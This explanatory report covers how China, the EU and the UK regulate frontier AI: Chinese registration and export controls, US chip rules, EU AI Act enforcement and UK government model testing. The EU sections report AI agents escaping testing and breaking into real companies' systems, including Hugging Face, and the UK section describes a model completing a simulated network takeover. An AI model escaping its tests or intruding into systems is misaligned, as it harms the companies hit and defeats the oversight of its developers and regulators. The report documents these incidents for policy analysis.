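A Chinese developer needs official approval before offering a chatbot to the public. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, list seven central agencies that jointly issued the rules requiring this, which took effect in August 2023. The rules apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a developer can train a model, use it internally or offer it only to foreigners without registering it.

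A Chinese start-up that has trained a chatbot first checks its training data and drops sources that contain too much illegal material. It then tests the model against a technical standard that regulators published in February 2024 and later turned into a national standard. The standard lists 31 risks, from inciting subversion of the state to discrimination and leaking trade secrets. The start-up must write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers it samples must be acceptable. The chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a separate set that it should answer. The 5% limit stops a developer from passing by blocking every question about politics.

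To register a chatbot, a start-up in Zhejiang sends its test questions, results and list of blocked keywords to the provincial branch of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials there try the model themselves and may ask for changes before they send the file to the national office in Beijing. If that office agrees, it adds the chatbot to a public list, and the start-up has to display the registration number. A company that only builds an app on a registered model goes through a simpler local procedure.

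The wait mattered commercially at first. Baidu presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until 31 August, two weeks after the rules took effect. Registration has since become fairly routine, and regulators had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

Registration lets Beijing decide which public chatbots can be released in China, much as a licence would. But the tests focus mainly on content and data, so a regulator learns little from them about whether a model can break into computer networks. They also come after training, when the developer has already decided what to build.

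### Money, computing power and guidance

The state invests in many developers without taking them over. Cheng and Lim find that it usually holds a minority stake and gains influence through board seats and preferred shares, while the founders often run the company. In 2021, for example, a state-backed company bought 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to name one of its three directors. Local governments invest too, often to attract a firm's offices and jobs. In March 2025 Zhipu raised money from city-owned funds in Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu.

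Cities and provinces offer grants, tax breaks and vouchers that pay part of a start-up's computing bill. At the national level, The Cairo Review reports that officials are pushing the largest state-owned enterprises to expand their computing capacity, and that a new five-year plan provides for the government to buy and lease compute. A developer that depends on this compute has a strong reason to follow official priorities, particularly when it cannot buy enough Nvidia chips.

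Government contracts are a weaker form of influence than they may seem, because they bring a favoured firm revenue but not necessarily plenty of government data for training. Cheng and Lim find that contracts and regulations tightly restrict how firms use this data, so firms often rely on public, synthetic or in-house data.

Officials can also give companies informal guidance. In September 2025 regulators reportedly told large technology firms to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Such guidance resembles the White House's informal request to Anthropic over Mythos Preview, but a Chinese developer is less able to refuse because the same officials may control its next permit, its subsidised compute and its managers' freedom to travel.

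### How much Beijing decides

Scholars disagree about how much central control these tools produce. Cheng and Lim cite Anu Bradford's *Digital Empires* (2023) as one of the works that describe a top-down system. Bradford's evidence includes censorship, surveillance and the campaign against large technology firms that began in 2020, when regulators halted a huge share sale by Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate. Within months, the government had shown that it could subdue the country's most prominent private company.

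In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja and colleagues statistically compared local political unrest with government purchases of facial-recognition technology. Local governments bought more of it after unrest, and the purchases reduced later protests. The firms that won these contracts went on to develop more software, including products for commercial customers. On this account, autocracy and AI innovation reinforce each other.

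Cheng and Lim reply with evidence from company constitutions, procurement contracts, policy documents and case studies of firms such as Baidu, Tencent, Huawei and iFlytek. They argue that the central government sets broad goals, local governments choose how to pursue them, and firms help shape the rules. Local officials mostly use financial support to win cooperation, and the state's minority stakes leave most decisions with company boards.

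Each side's evidence has limits. Facial recognition is an unusual case because the police are a major customer, while DeepSeek makes its money quite differently. Company constitutions would not record informal instructions, such as a phone call from a ministry. Cheng and Lim accept that public documents cannot reveal every channel of state influence.

Their paper also predates the measures of 2026, most of which came from central ministries. Local officials and firms still have some part in such measures. When ByteDance needed an export licence for its technology in 2020, it applied to Beijing's city commerce bureau. In answers reproduced in IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), the Commerce Ministry says it consulted major companies before proposing new export controls in October 2026. It seems most plausible that developers have a lot of freedom over research and products until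 central officials decide that something is a matter of national security.

### The reversal of the Manus sale

In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, for $2 billion. Manus had Chinese founders but had moved to Singapore. In April 2026 China's state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, ordered Meta to unwind the purchase.

ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology, traces the order to a security review of the investment, led by the planning agency. China's 2019 Foreign Investment Law makes the result of such a review final, so the companies could not challenge it in a Chinese court. Anthropic, by contrast, sued within days over its treatment by the Pentagon.

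Manus had built its product on other companies' models, including Anthropic's Claude, so Beijing was probably trying to keep engineers and know-how in China more than any particular model weights. The order also showed other founders that moving abroad might not put their companies beyond Beijing's reach. Officials opened investigations into whether Manus and other start-ups that had left China had broken export-control law, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In early June the government tightened its control of overseas deals that involve Chinese investors, technology or data.

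### Travel approval and the summer talks

Bloomberg reported in May that officials were also limiting foreign travel by leading AI staff at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. China has long had similar limits for nuclear scientists and executives of state firms, but it was now applying them to private-sector employees.

The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that by September the government had extended the requirement to spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives, who need approval even for short trips abroad. Officials have told the affected people individually and plan to add more over time. These reports rest on anonymous sources, and the number of people covered has not been made public. Separate rules on exit bans, which stop a person from leaving the country, took effect on 15 September and cover possible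 violations of industrial and technological security.

Over the summer, the Commerce Ministry held meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu about limiting foreign access to their best models. According to Reuters' sources, the talks covered both closed and open models, including unreleased ones. Officials discussed making it a national-security offence to leak or steal AI technology, and restricting who could fund AI start-ups. Two sources said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos against Chinese interests.

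Chinese legal experts who met in May proposed a milder approach, with a simple filing for basic open-source tools and security reviews for more advanced ones, according to a summary in a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Developers would have to keep the most sensitive frontier models unpublished or restrict them to domestic use. None of this was yet policy, but it shows that officials and their advisers were considering limits on open weights well before the October proposal.

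### Announcement 48

On 16 October the commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest concern biomedicine and solar power. The ministries would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17.

China's export bans cover some AI tools for writing malicious code, powerful agents for sensitive uses such as defence, and large models trained on "core data", the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions On The Export Of Advanced* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that models trained on "important data", a less sensitive class, would need a licence. China's internet regulator defines important data broadly, as information whose leak could endanger national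 security, the economy, social stability or public safety.

A model's core technology would also need a licence if the model meets any one of three tests:

- The developer used at least 10²⁶ computing operations to train it.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up its weights.
- It ranks in the global top ten on a measure such as performance, usage or safety.

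Core technology includes the weights, source code, architecture and training methods. California's SB 53 uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. No Chinese model was known to have reached it by 20 October. According to ChinaTalk, the largest had used about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a fifth of that amount. But four recent models, including Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, had more than 2 trillion parameters. The parameter test will probably affect more developers soon, because Alibaba has announced plans for models with 5 to 10 trillion.

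Parameter count can be a better measure of Chinese models than compute because many of them activate only a small part of the network for each piece of text. This design reduces the compute needed, so a very large model can stay far below 10²⁶ operations. A developer could still avoid the parameter test by keeping its model just under 2 trillion parameters. The top-ten test would be harder to plan for, since the draft names no official ranking and a high place on one narrow measure might be enough.

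### One model sent abroad in three ways

Suppose a developer in Beijing has trained a model with 2.5 trillion parameters, of which 100 billion are active at a time. It used 30 trillion tokens, the word fragments that models process. Some 60 billion of those tokens were important data, such as detailed records of the power grid. A common estimate of training compute is six times the active parameters times the number of tokens:

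6 × 10¹¹ × (3 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations

The model is therefore well below the compute threshold but exceeds the parameter threshold. It also falls under the separate rule on important data. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by a Chinese law firm, describes an exception if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the developer meets several other conditions. The share here is 0.2%, but even if it were below 0.1%, the developer would need a licence because of the model's size.

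Whether it needs a licence for a particular deal depends on what leaves China:

| Route abroad | What leaves China | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Online service run from China | Answers to users' questions | Outside the export controls |
| Foreign customer's servers | The weights | Licence required |
| Developer's own cloud abroad | The weights, which stay in the developer's hands | Licence required, but it may be automatic |
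| Open weights | The weights, for anyone to copy | Automatic licence before release |

Under the Chinese ministry's proposal, a Chinese developer would not need an export licence to let a German manufacturer pay to use the model online. It would need to check the rules again if it also gave the manufacturer controlled technical documents. The US Commerce Department took the opposite position in June, when it treated foreigners' online use of Fable 5 as an export. The Chinese proposal protects developers' overseas revenue, but it leaves foreign rivals free to distil a model by training their own on its answers.

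The manufacturer might prefer to run the model on its own servers in Munich, perhaps to keep its designs private. The developer would then have to send the manufacturer the weights, which counts as an export even if the developer keeps all the intellectual property. Officials could refuse an export licence. The ministry exempts "lightweight" versions that run on a device, but it has not defined the term, so it is unclear whether a smaller model derived from this one would qualify.

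The draft export controls would make it easier to publish model weights than to sell them privately, even though publication makes them available to everyone, including foreign armies. The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases of restricted AI technology, and Global Times' *China’s proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* reports that exports could proceed upon registration. Technology already in the public domain would be exempt, but this would not cover a first release, because the weights are private until the developer publishes them.

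The Munich customer could then download the weights it had been unable to buy. A licence requirement for private sales therefore does little to contain a model that its developer is willing to publish. It matters more for closed models, and for the source code and training methods that most "open" developers keep secret. Automatic licensing also gives the ministry advance notice of each major release, and a procedure for stopping one if officials later decided to.

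### What is in force

The licences and bans are still proposals. Public comments closed on 15 November, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026) described the changes as proposed on 3 December. Some developers have a reason to publish large models before the rules become final, because the weights would already be public by then.

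One part of Announcement 48 took effect immediately. Until the final list appears, a company must register before it exports any of the 40 technologies, even if the export was already under way on 16 October. This applies to sales of the technology, licences for use abroad and changes that put the technology under foreign control, which include deals like the sale of Manus. ChinaTalk found no such interim requirement in earlier revisions of the list and thinks Beijing is collecting information before it decides what to license.

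DeepSeek and MiniMax, a developer based in Shanghai, reportedly registered within a week. A social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV announced this on 22 October. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says*, translates the post as saying the firms had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". The Chinese wording in IT之家's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* means something closer to the firms having registered and then completed their open-source releases and overseas licensing. The difference matters because the interim rule requires registration and does not mention permission.

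Neither company confirmed the report when Reuters asked. If accurate, the report suggests officials expect developers to register open releases, a point Announcement 48 leaves unclear. It also suggests registration can be quick, at least for two prominent firms whose success the government wanted to publicise.

### The American rule on overseas data centres

A month later, on 16 November, after a scandal at Nvidia, the US Commerce Department announced a rule against Chinese developers renting Nvidia chips in other countries. The rule took effect three days later. Developers had been renting chips abroad, especially in South-East Asia, because the United States restricts the sale of advanced chips to China.

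Chip suppliers now need an American licence to sell advanced chips to a data centre that will rent a large amount of computing power to companies based in China. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the threshold at the equivalent of about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. That is too few to train a leading model. Even if each chip performed 10¹⁵ operations per second without interruption, 330 of them would need almost two years to supply the compute used to train China's largest models.

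The rule also requires licences for chip exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts some shipments to American-owned companies. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* adds that existing data centres have 90 days to get approval to keep serving Chinese customers. That period ends on 17 February 2027. The Commerce Department will decide each request individually, so some access could continue.

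Before the rule, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, according to NDTV Profit's *US Chip Curbs Force Xi To Weigh Response Before Trump Summit*. It expected smuggling to supply another 7%, far below the share Epoch AI estimated for 2025. How much compute China loses will depend on how well Washington enforces the rule.

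### Delays and Huawei chips

Zhipu had planned to release its GLM-5.5 model in November. Reuters reported on 26 November, according to VOA, that the model was behind schedule and that one source thought the American rule could delay it until early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if the company lost all its overseas compute.

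These predictions are anonymous. GLM-5.5's delay is also hard to attribute to the new rule, because the model was already late a week after the rule took effect. Existing data centres could still apply to continue their service, and Zhipu had a chip shortage in any case. American developers were also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted distillation efforts by several Chinese developers, including Zhipu and Moonshot. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced the improvements in Kimi K3.

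Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects that limits on distillation would slow post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between major releases. He expects that losing overseas compute would mainly affect the long pre-training runs behind new flagship models.

Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more heavily on overseas compute than others, while many developers combine Nvidia chips with Chinese ones. Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend processors. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba's chief executive has said that the company is training its next Qwen models on chips it designed itself (AFP, in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*).

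Chinese firms already used domestic chips to run finished models, but training is harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. Triolo thinks it will be clear in 2027 whether Huawei's systems can do this reliably at close to Western performance. Chan expects the gap with American models to widen at first, while Chinese developers gradually become less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. Investors seemed to expect something similar. On the day after the announcement, shares in Zhipu and MiniMax fell by more than 6%, while those of the chipmaker SMIC rose by as much as 9%.

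Beijing's response has been cautious. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that on 17 November the Commerce Ministry promised countermeasures if Washington persisted. The ministry does not appear to have announced any by early December. China could restrict exports of rare-earth minerals, on which American industry depends, but this would endanger a trade truce days after President Xi Jinping met Trump in Shenzhen, and retaliation would not give Zhipu or Moonshot more chips.

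The government has more influence over how people in China discuss the problem. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, wrote a widely shared post titled "China's AI Models Face Their Darkest Hour". The post then disappeared from the internet, though it is unclear whether censors removed it.

### Talent, openness and foreign compute

The Chinese government wants to keep valuable technology at home, but the country's developers became valuable partly through contact with the rest of the world. The Cairo Review warns of gradual "over-steering", in which official control slows research and drives researchers away. The risk varies by measure.

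Travel controls probably carry the greatest risk for the least benefit. Researchers who cannot attend conferences lose useful contacts, while those who want to steal secrets can often send them without travelling. Ambitious engineers may also leave early in their careers, before they become important enough to need approval to travel. This risk is somewhat limited because far fewer AI researchers now move to the United States than in 2017. No public figures show whether departures from China have increased.

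The government has been more careful with open weights. Chinese developers gave up some revenue by publishing their models but gained foreign users who might not have trusted a closed Chinese service. The Fable 5 shutdown made these downloadable models more appealing. Licensing preserves most of this advantage as long as it remains automatic, but refusing even one major open release could make foreign customers doubt that they would receive the next version. The ministry also offers easier exports to members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, a body that China promotes (谢 and 黄, 2026, *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*).

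Money is easier to replace. Limits on American investment deprive start-ups of experienced backers and of the chance to sell themselves profitably to firms such as Meta. But DeepSeek reportedly raised $15 billion in October from Tencent and the battery maker CATL, which suggests that the strongest developers can find capital in China. Smaller firms may find it harder, and their founders now know that Beijing can reverse the sale of a company to a foreign buyer.

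Foreign compute is the hardest of these needs for Beijing to meet. Announcement 48 would give automatic licences to Chinese companies that build and run their own data centres overseas, so the ministry clearly expected developers to keep using foreign compute. A month later, the United States restricted the supply of chips to many data centres that serve these developers. A developer that wants to train a very large model in Malaysia may now need Beijing's permission to send its code there and Washington's permission for the chips. Beijing can make its own approval automatic, but the American decision will matter more until Huawei's systems can handle the largest training runs.

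## Regulation and testing in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The United States and China govern frontier AI developers whose offices and staff are mostly within their own borders. The European Union and the United Kingdom have few frontier developers apart from Mistral and the American-owned Google DeepMind. A European official who wants to know how a new Claude or GPT model behaves has to get that information from a company in California, and the US government may object.

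The EU has passed a law that applies to any developer selling in its market. The UK has no equivalent law and relies on a government institute that developers allow to test their models.

### Who the AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates companies that place general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever those companies are based. Each of these "providers" must keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content.

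Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. This threshold is a tenth of the one in California's SB 53 and low enough to cover China's largest models.

The developer must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive, within two weeks of meeting the threshold, and can try to show that its model does not pose such a risk. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as posing one. The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* describes one route, in which a panel of outside experts votes by simple majority to alert the Commission to a model.

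Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by attacking them, and reduce the risks they find. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The dangers they must consider include chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, hacking and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). These duties apply even if a developer publishes the model's weights.

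A developer can release a model in the EU without a licence or prior approval. The Commission can act afterwards if it thinks the developer has broken the rules.

### The Code of Practice

The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. Independent experts supplied much of the detail in a Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't follow the Code must find another way to show that it complies with the Act.

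OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Code, while xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act.

The safety chapter resembles the developers' own policies, but signatories must also report to the Commission's AI Office. Each signatory writes a safety framework and submits a report on each systemic-risk model by the time the model goes on the market. It must usually bring in independent evaluators too. It has five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 53 allows 15 days for most incidents.

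Much still depends on the developer's honesty. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises an open letter to EU leaders in which several civil-society groups and researchers make this point. They want the EU to be able to check developers' claims about compute and test results for itself.

### The largest possible fine

The Commission gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Commission can demand documents, access a model to evaluate it, require a developer to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that in extreme cases the Commission can restrict a model, withdraw it from the market or recall it.

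For a provider with €20 billion of turnover, the calculation is:

3% × €20 billion = €600 million

The maximum fine is €600 million, because that is more than €15 million. The €15 million figure is the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million. A start-up with €100 million of turnover could in theory have to pay 15% of it.

A large developer could survive a €600 million fine, but losing the European market would hurt it much more. If it earned a fifth of its €20 billion turnover in the EU, a withdrawal order would cost it €4 billion a year, nearly seven times the maximum fine, and some customers would not come back. The Commission has no police powers in California, but it can make it illegal to sell the model to a bank in Frankfurt. Its main leverage is therefore its control over market access, with the fine serving more as a warning.

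An order to withdraw a model would also take it away from the bank in Frankfurt. An EU official admitted to AFP that the bloc may hesitate to use its full powers against American firms because Europe depends on their technology (The New Indian Express, *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*). A developer that knows this may doubt that the EU would ever order a withdrawal.

The Commission must follow a published procedure before it fines a provider. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in force since 10 August, that covers how providers must give evaluators access to a model and how the Commission chooses independent experts. The regulation also lets a provider see the case file and respond to preliminary findings. Anthropic had no comparable rights when the US Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreigners'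 access to Fable 5.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets. In one, the office asked developers of the most advanced models about security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

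The break-ins by AI agents soon became the more urgent subject. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic had already given the AI Office documents voluntarily, but that the Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. On 9 October the panel of experts held a special meeting on loss of control and discussed whether people can still monitor new models, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

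On 6 November the AI Office sent both companies more questions. According to Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which of them happened in Europe, which models were responsible and what the companies had changed since.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed the incident reports that the Act requires. But she told ECO and other Portuguese media that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing (*Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). A duty to report cannot help when the developer has not noticed the incident. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google also disclosed an incident in September,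 in which a Gemini model entered the systems of three real companies during a test.

On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission was planning formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information. Four months after gaining its powers, the Commission had not announced a fine or a restriction on any frontier model.

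Competition and technology investigations in Brussels often take years, so that pace is not unusual, but AI developers release new models every few months. Staffing may slow the Commission further. AFP puts the AI Office at about 125 people. An earlier count in Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* had 40 of 140 staff working on safety. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation by the think tank Pour Demain that the office have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030.

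### Models that escape during testing

OpenAI and Anthropic may have a defence, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the break-ins happened during tests. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led its negotiations on the Act, complain that this leaves Europeans "unprotected".

The Commission disagrees. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* accepts that the rules do not apply to testing itself, but argues that they apply once a model escapes the test and affects the EU market, which he believes happened with Hugging Face.

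The text of the Act gives the Commission some support, because it requires providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks from the "development" of those models as well as from their sale and use. This argument is good when the escaped model is a new version of one already on sale, but weaker when it is a research model that the developer never meant to sell. OpenAI attributed the Hugging Face break-in mainly to such a research model.

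Bloomberg's sources suggest the Commission could instead treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. It would then be judging the company's precautions more than the escaped model, but it would still have to explain why the research exemption does not cover those precautions. A court may have to decide whether the exemption applies. If the developers win, the EU will have no authority under the Act over internal research, where the most serious known incidents occurred.

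### What the Omnibus postponed

The US government and European companies both pressed the EU to relax the Act. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned European leaders that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. In July 2025, more than 40 chief executives, including those of Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models.

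The EU gave way on part of the Act by postponing its rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which had been due to apply in August 2026. The delay was part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), systems used in areas such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing now have until 2 December 2027. AI in products such as medical devices and lifts has until 2 August 2028. The official reason for the delay was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The EU also dropped separate proposed rules that would have made it easier to sue AI companies for harm.

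Defenders of the Act reply that its core duties survived, and for frontier AI they are right. The executives did not get the pause they wanted for general-purpose models, and the powers to investigate and fine providers of those models took effect on schedule. The Omnibus also enlarged the AI Office's role. CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* explains that the office now has sole responsibility for AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as a chatbot that a developer builds on its own model. From 2 December 2026, the Omnibus also bans AI systems that generate non-consensual sexual images.

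Outside pressure may affect enforcement more than it affected the text. Bloomberg notes that formal proceedings could increase tension with Washington, and the Commission can avoid that by taking longer over its questions.

### How the UK tests models

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and, by its own account, has more than 100 technical staff. Developers give it access to their models voluntarily, as it cannot order them to. They often do so before release, and sometimes switch off safeguards so that testers can see what a model can do without them.

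The institute's staff test a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects, set it long tasks in simulated computer networks and try to break its safeguards. They send the results to the developer, which decides what to do about them. In 2025, for example, they sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, and OpenAI fixed some of them.

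Developers have good reasons to cooperate with government testing. They get free work from specialists, some of whom know things about weapons or cyberattacks that a company cannot easily learn, and they can tell customers that a government has examined the model. But these reasons are weakest when a developer is in a hurry or expects a bad result.

### The test of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the institute published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. Part of it used a simulated company network called "The Last Ones". To take over the network, an attacker must complete 32 steps in sequence, starting with a search for weak points. The institute estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours.

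Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. On average it completed 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

With three successes in ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 7% and 65%. The simulation was also easier than a real attack on a well-run company, because no staff defended the network and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. The result is good evidence that Mythos Preview could take over a small, poorly defended network once it was inside, but much weaker evidence that it could do the same to a bank or a power company.

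Even so, within days of Anthropic announcing Mythos, the UK government had its own measurement of a capability that worried the US government. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had to negotiate for months before it could test the model, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026).

### The argument over a British AI bill

The Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to introduce binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. That July the new government restated the aim in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for legislation. It has since repeatedly delayed the bill, partly because ministers want AI investment and do not want to diverge far from US policy.

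Supporters of a bill argue that a developer can withdraw voluntary access when it matters most. Google told TIME in 2025 that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the UK AI Security Institute only after releasing the model. The institute had no legal means of objecting. Sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking an international commitment to test models safely, which it had signed a year earlier.

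Opponents worry that compulsion would damage a relationship that works fairly well. Engineers may speak less openly to a regulator who could fine their employer than to testers who want to help them fix a problem. The UK is also a smaller market than the EU, so a developer could more easily postpone its British release than change its plans.

A narrow bill could meet some of these objections. Parliament could require developers to give the institute access to a model for a fixed period before releasing it in the UK, and leave any penalties to a different body. This would have dealt with the Gemini case. It would not give the government the power to block a dangerous model, which many supporters of a bill also want.

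### Legal power and technical access

The EU and the UK have each developed something that the other lacks:

| | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for seeing a model | Legal duty on providers in the EU market | Agreement with the developer |
| Usual timing | At release or later | Often before release |
| What officials can learn | Safety documents, incident reports and the results of any evaluation they order | What the model can do in the institute's own tests, and how well its safeguards hold |
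| What they can stop | Supply in the EU | Nothing, though the developer may choose to make changes or wait |
| If the developer refuses | A fine or removal from the market | Bad publicity and political pressure |

Technical access has so far been more useful for finding out what a model can do. An evaluator who tests a model directly can discover something the developer missed, whereas the Commission has mostly been reading developers' written answers. The Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment. Its legal right to evaluate models will be more useful once it has those environments and the staff to use them.

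Legal power matters once officials know about a danger and the developer disagrees with them. If the British institute found that a model could take over well-defended networks, it could warn the developer and ministers, but the developer could still lawfully release the model. The Commission could order the model off the EU market, though perhaps only after its release. Neither the institute nor the Commission could stop the developer from continuing to train the model in California.

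Both approaches work badly when a developer keeps its model out of Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. The Commission gains little by threatening to remove a model from a market where it isn't sold, and criminals elsewhere could still use the model to attack European hospitals.

Access is even harder to get when the developer's own government withholds the model. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen said in the spring that access to models would become mandatory once the Commission's powers took effect in August. But the Act applies to models on the EU market, and the US government had restricted who could use Mythos abroad. If the EU demanded access and the US prohibited it, an American developer would probably obey the US government, which can prosecute its executives. The British institute's good relations with Anthropic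 did not protect its access under the June export order.

The EU official who spoke to AFP admitted that Europe could lose access to a model again and suggested, as a remedy, that it build its own technology. Benifei wants a publicly funded "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. Such a project would take years and might not catch up with the American developers, but no foreign government could switch off its models.

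## State-owned and state-funded developers, and proposals to nationalise

Under a "CERN for AI", European governments would both own and regulate an AI developer. Governments in the Gulf and Asia already own or fund developers, though none of these developers matches the best American companies. In 2026, President Trump and some of his strongest opponents suggested that the public should own part of OpenAI and its competitors. People debating these proposals often bring up atomic energy, which the US government once owned almost completely.

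### The atomic monopoly

After the US Army's Manhattan Project built the first atomic bombs in 1945, Congress gave peacetime control of the technology to a civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), through the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. The AEC owned all fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and nearly every plant that produced it. Private inventors could not hold patents on atomic weapons. Information about making these weapons was secret from the moment it existed, even if a private scientist had developed it independently.

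The US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) left most of the daily work to contractors. The University of California managed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, and General Electric ran the plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State. The contractors hired the scientists and engineers, while the AEC owned the sites and decided what each site produced.

In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build and own reactors under an AEC licence, although the government kept ownership of the fuel until 1964. The government has never given up its monopoly on nuclear weapons. The AEC had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety. Critics complained that promotion came first, and in 1974 Congress abolished the agency and gave the two jobs to separate bodies.

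Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, drew on this history in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted that the US government would soon organise a Manhattan Project for AI. The comparison is weakest on ownership. In 1946 the government already owned the plants and the plutonium, so Congress could keep them without compensating shareholders, whereas private investors own the AI developers and their suppliers. The research group Convergence Analysis noted in its 2024 forecast *Soft Nationalization* that Nvidia alone was then worth $3 trillion, and doubted that the government could find a legal and affordable way to buy it.

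AI and atomic energy also differ as technologies. Producing plutonium takes large industrial plants, while a thief can copy model weights onto a few hard drives. Atomic energy had hardly any paying customers in 1946, whereas millions of people already use AI models at work.

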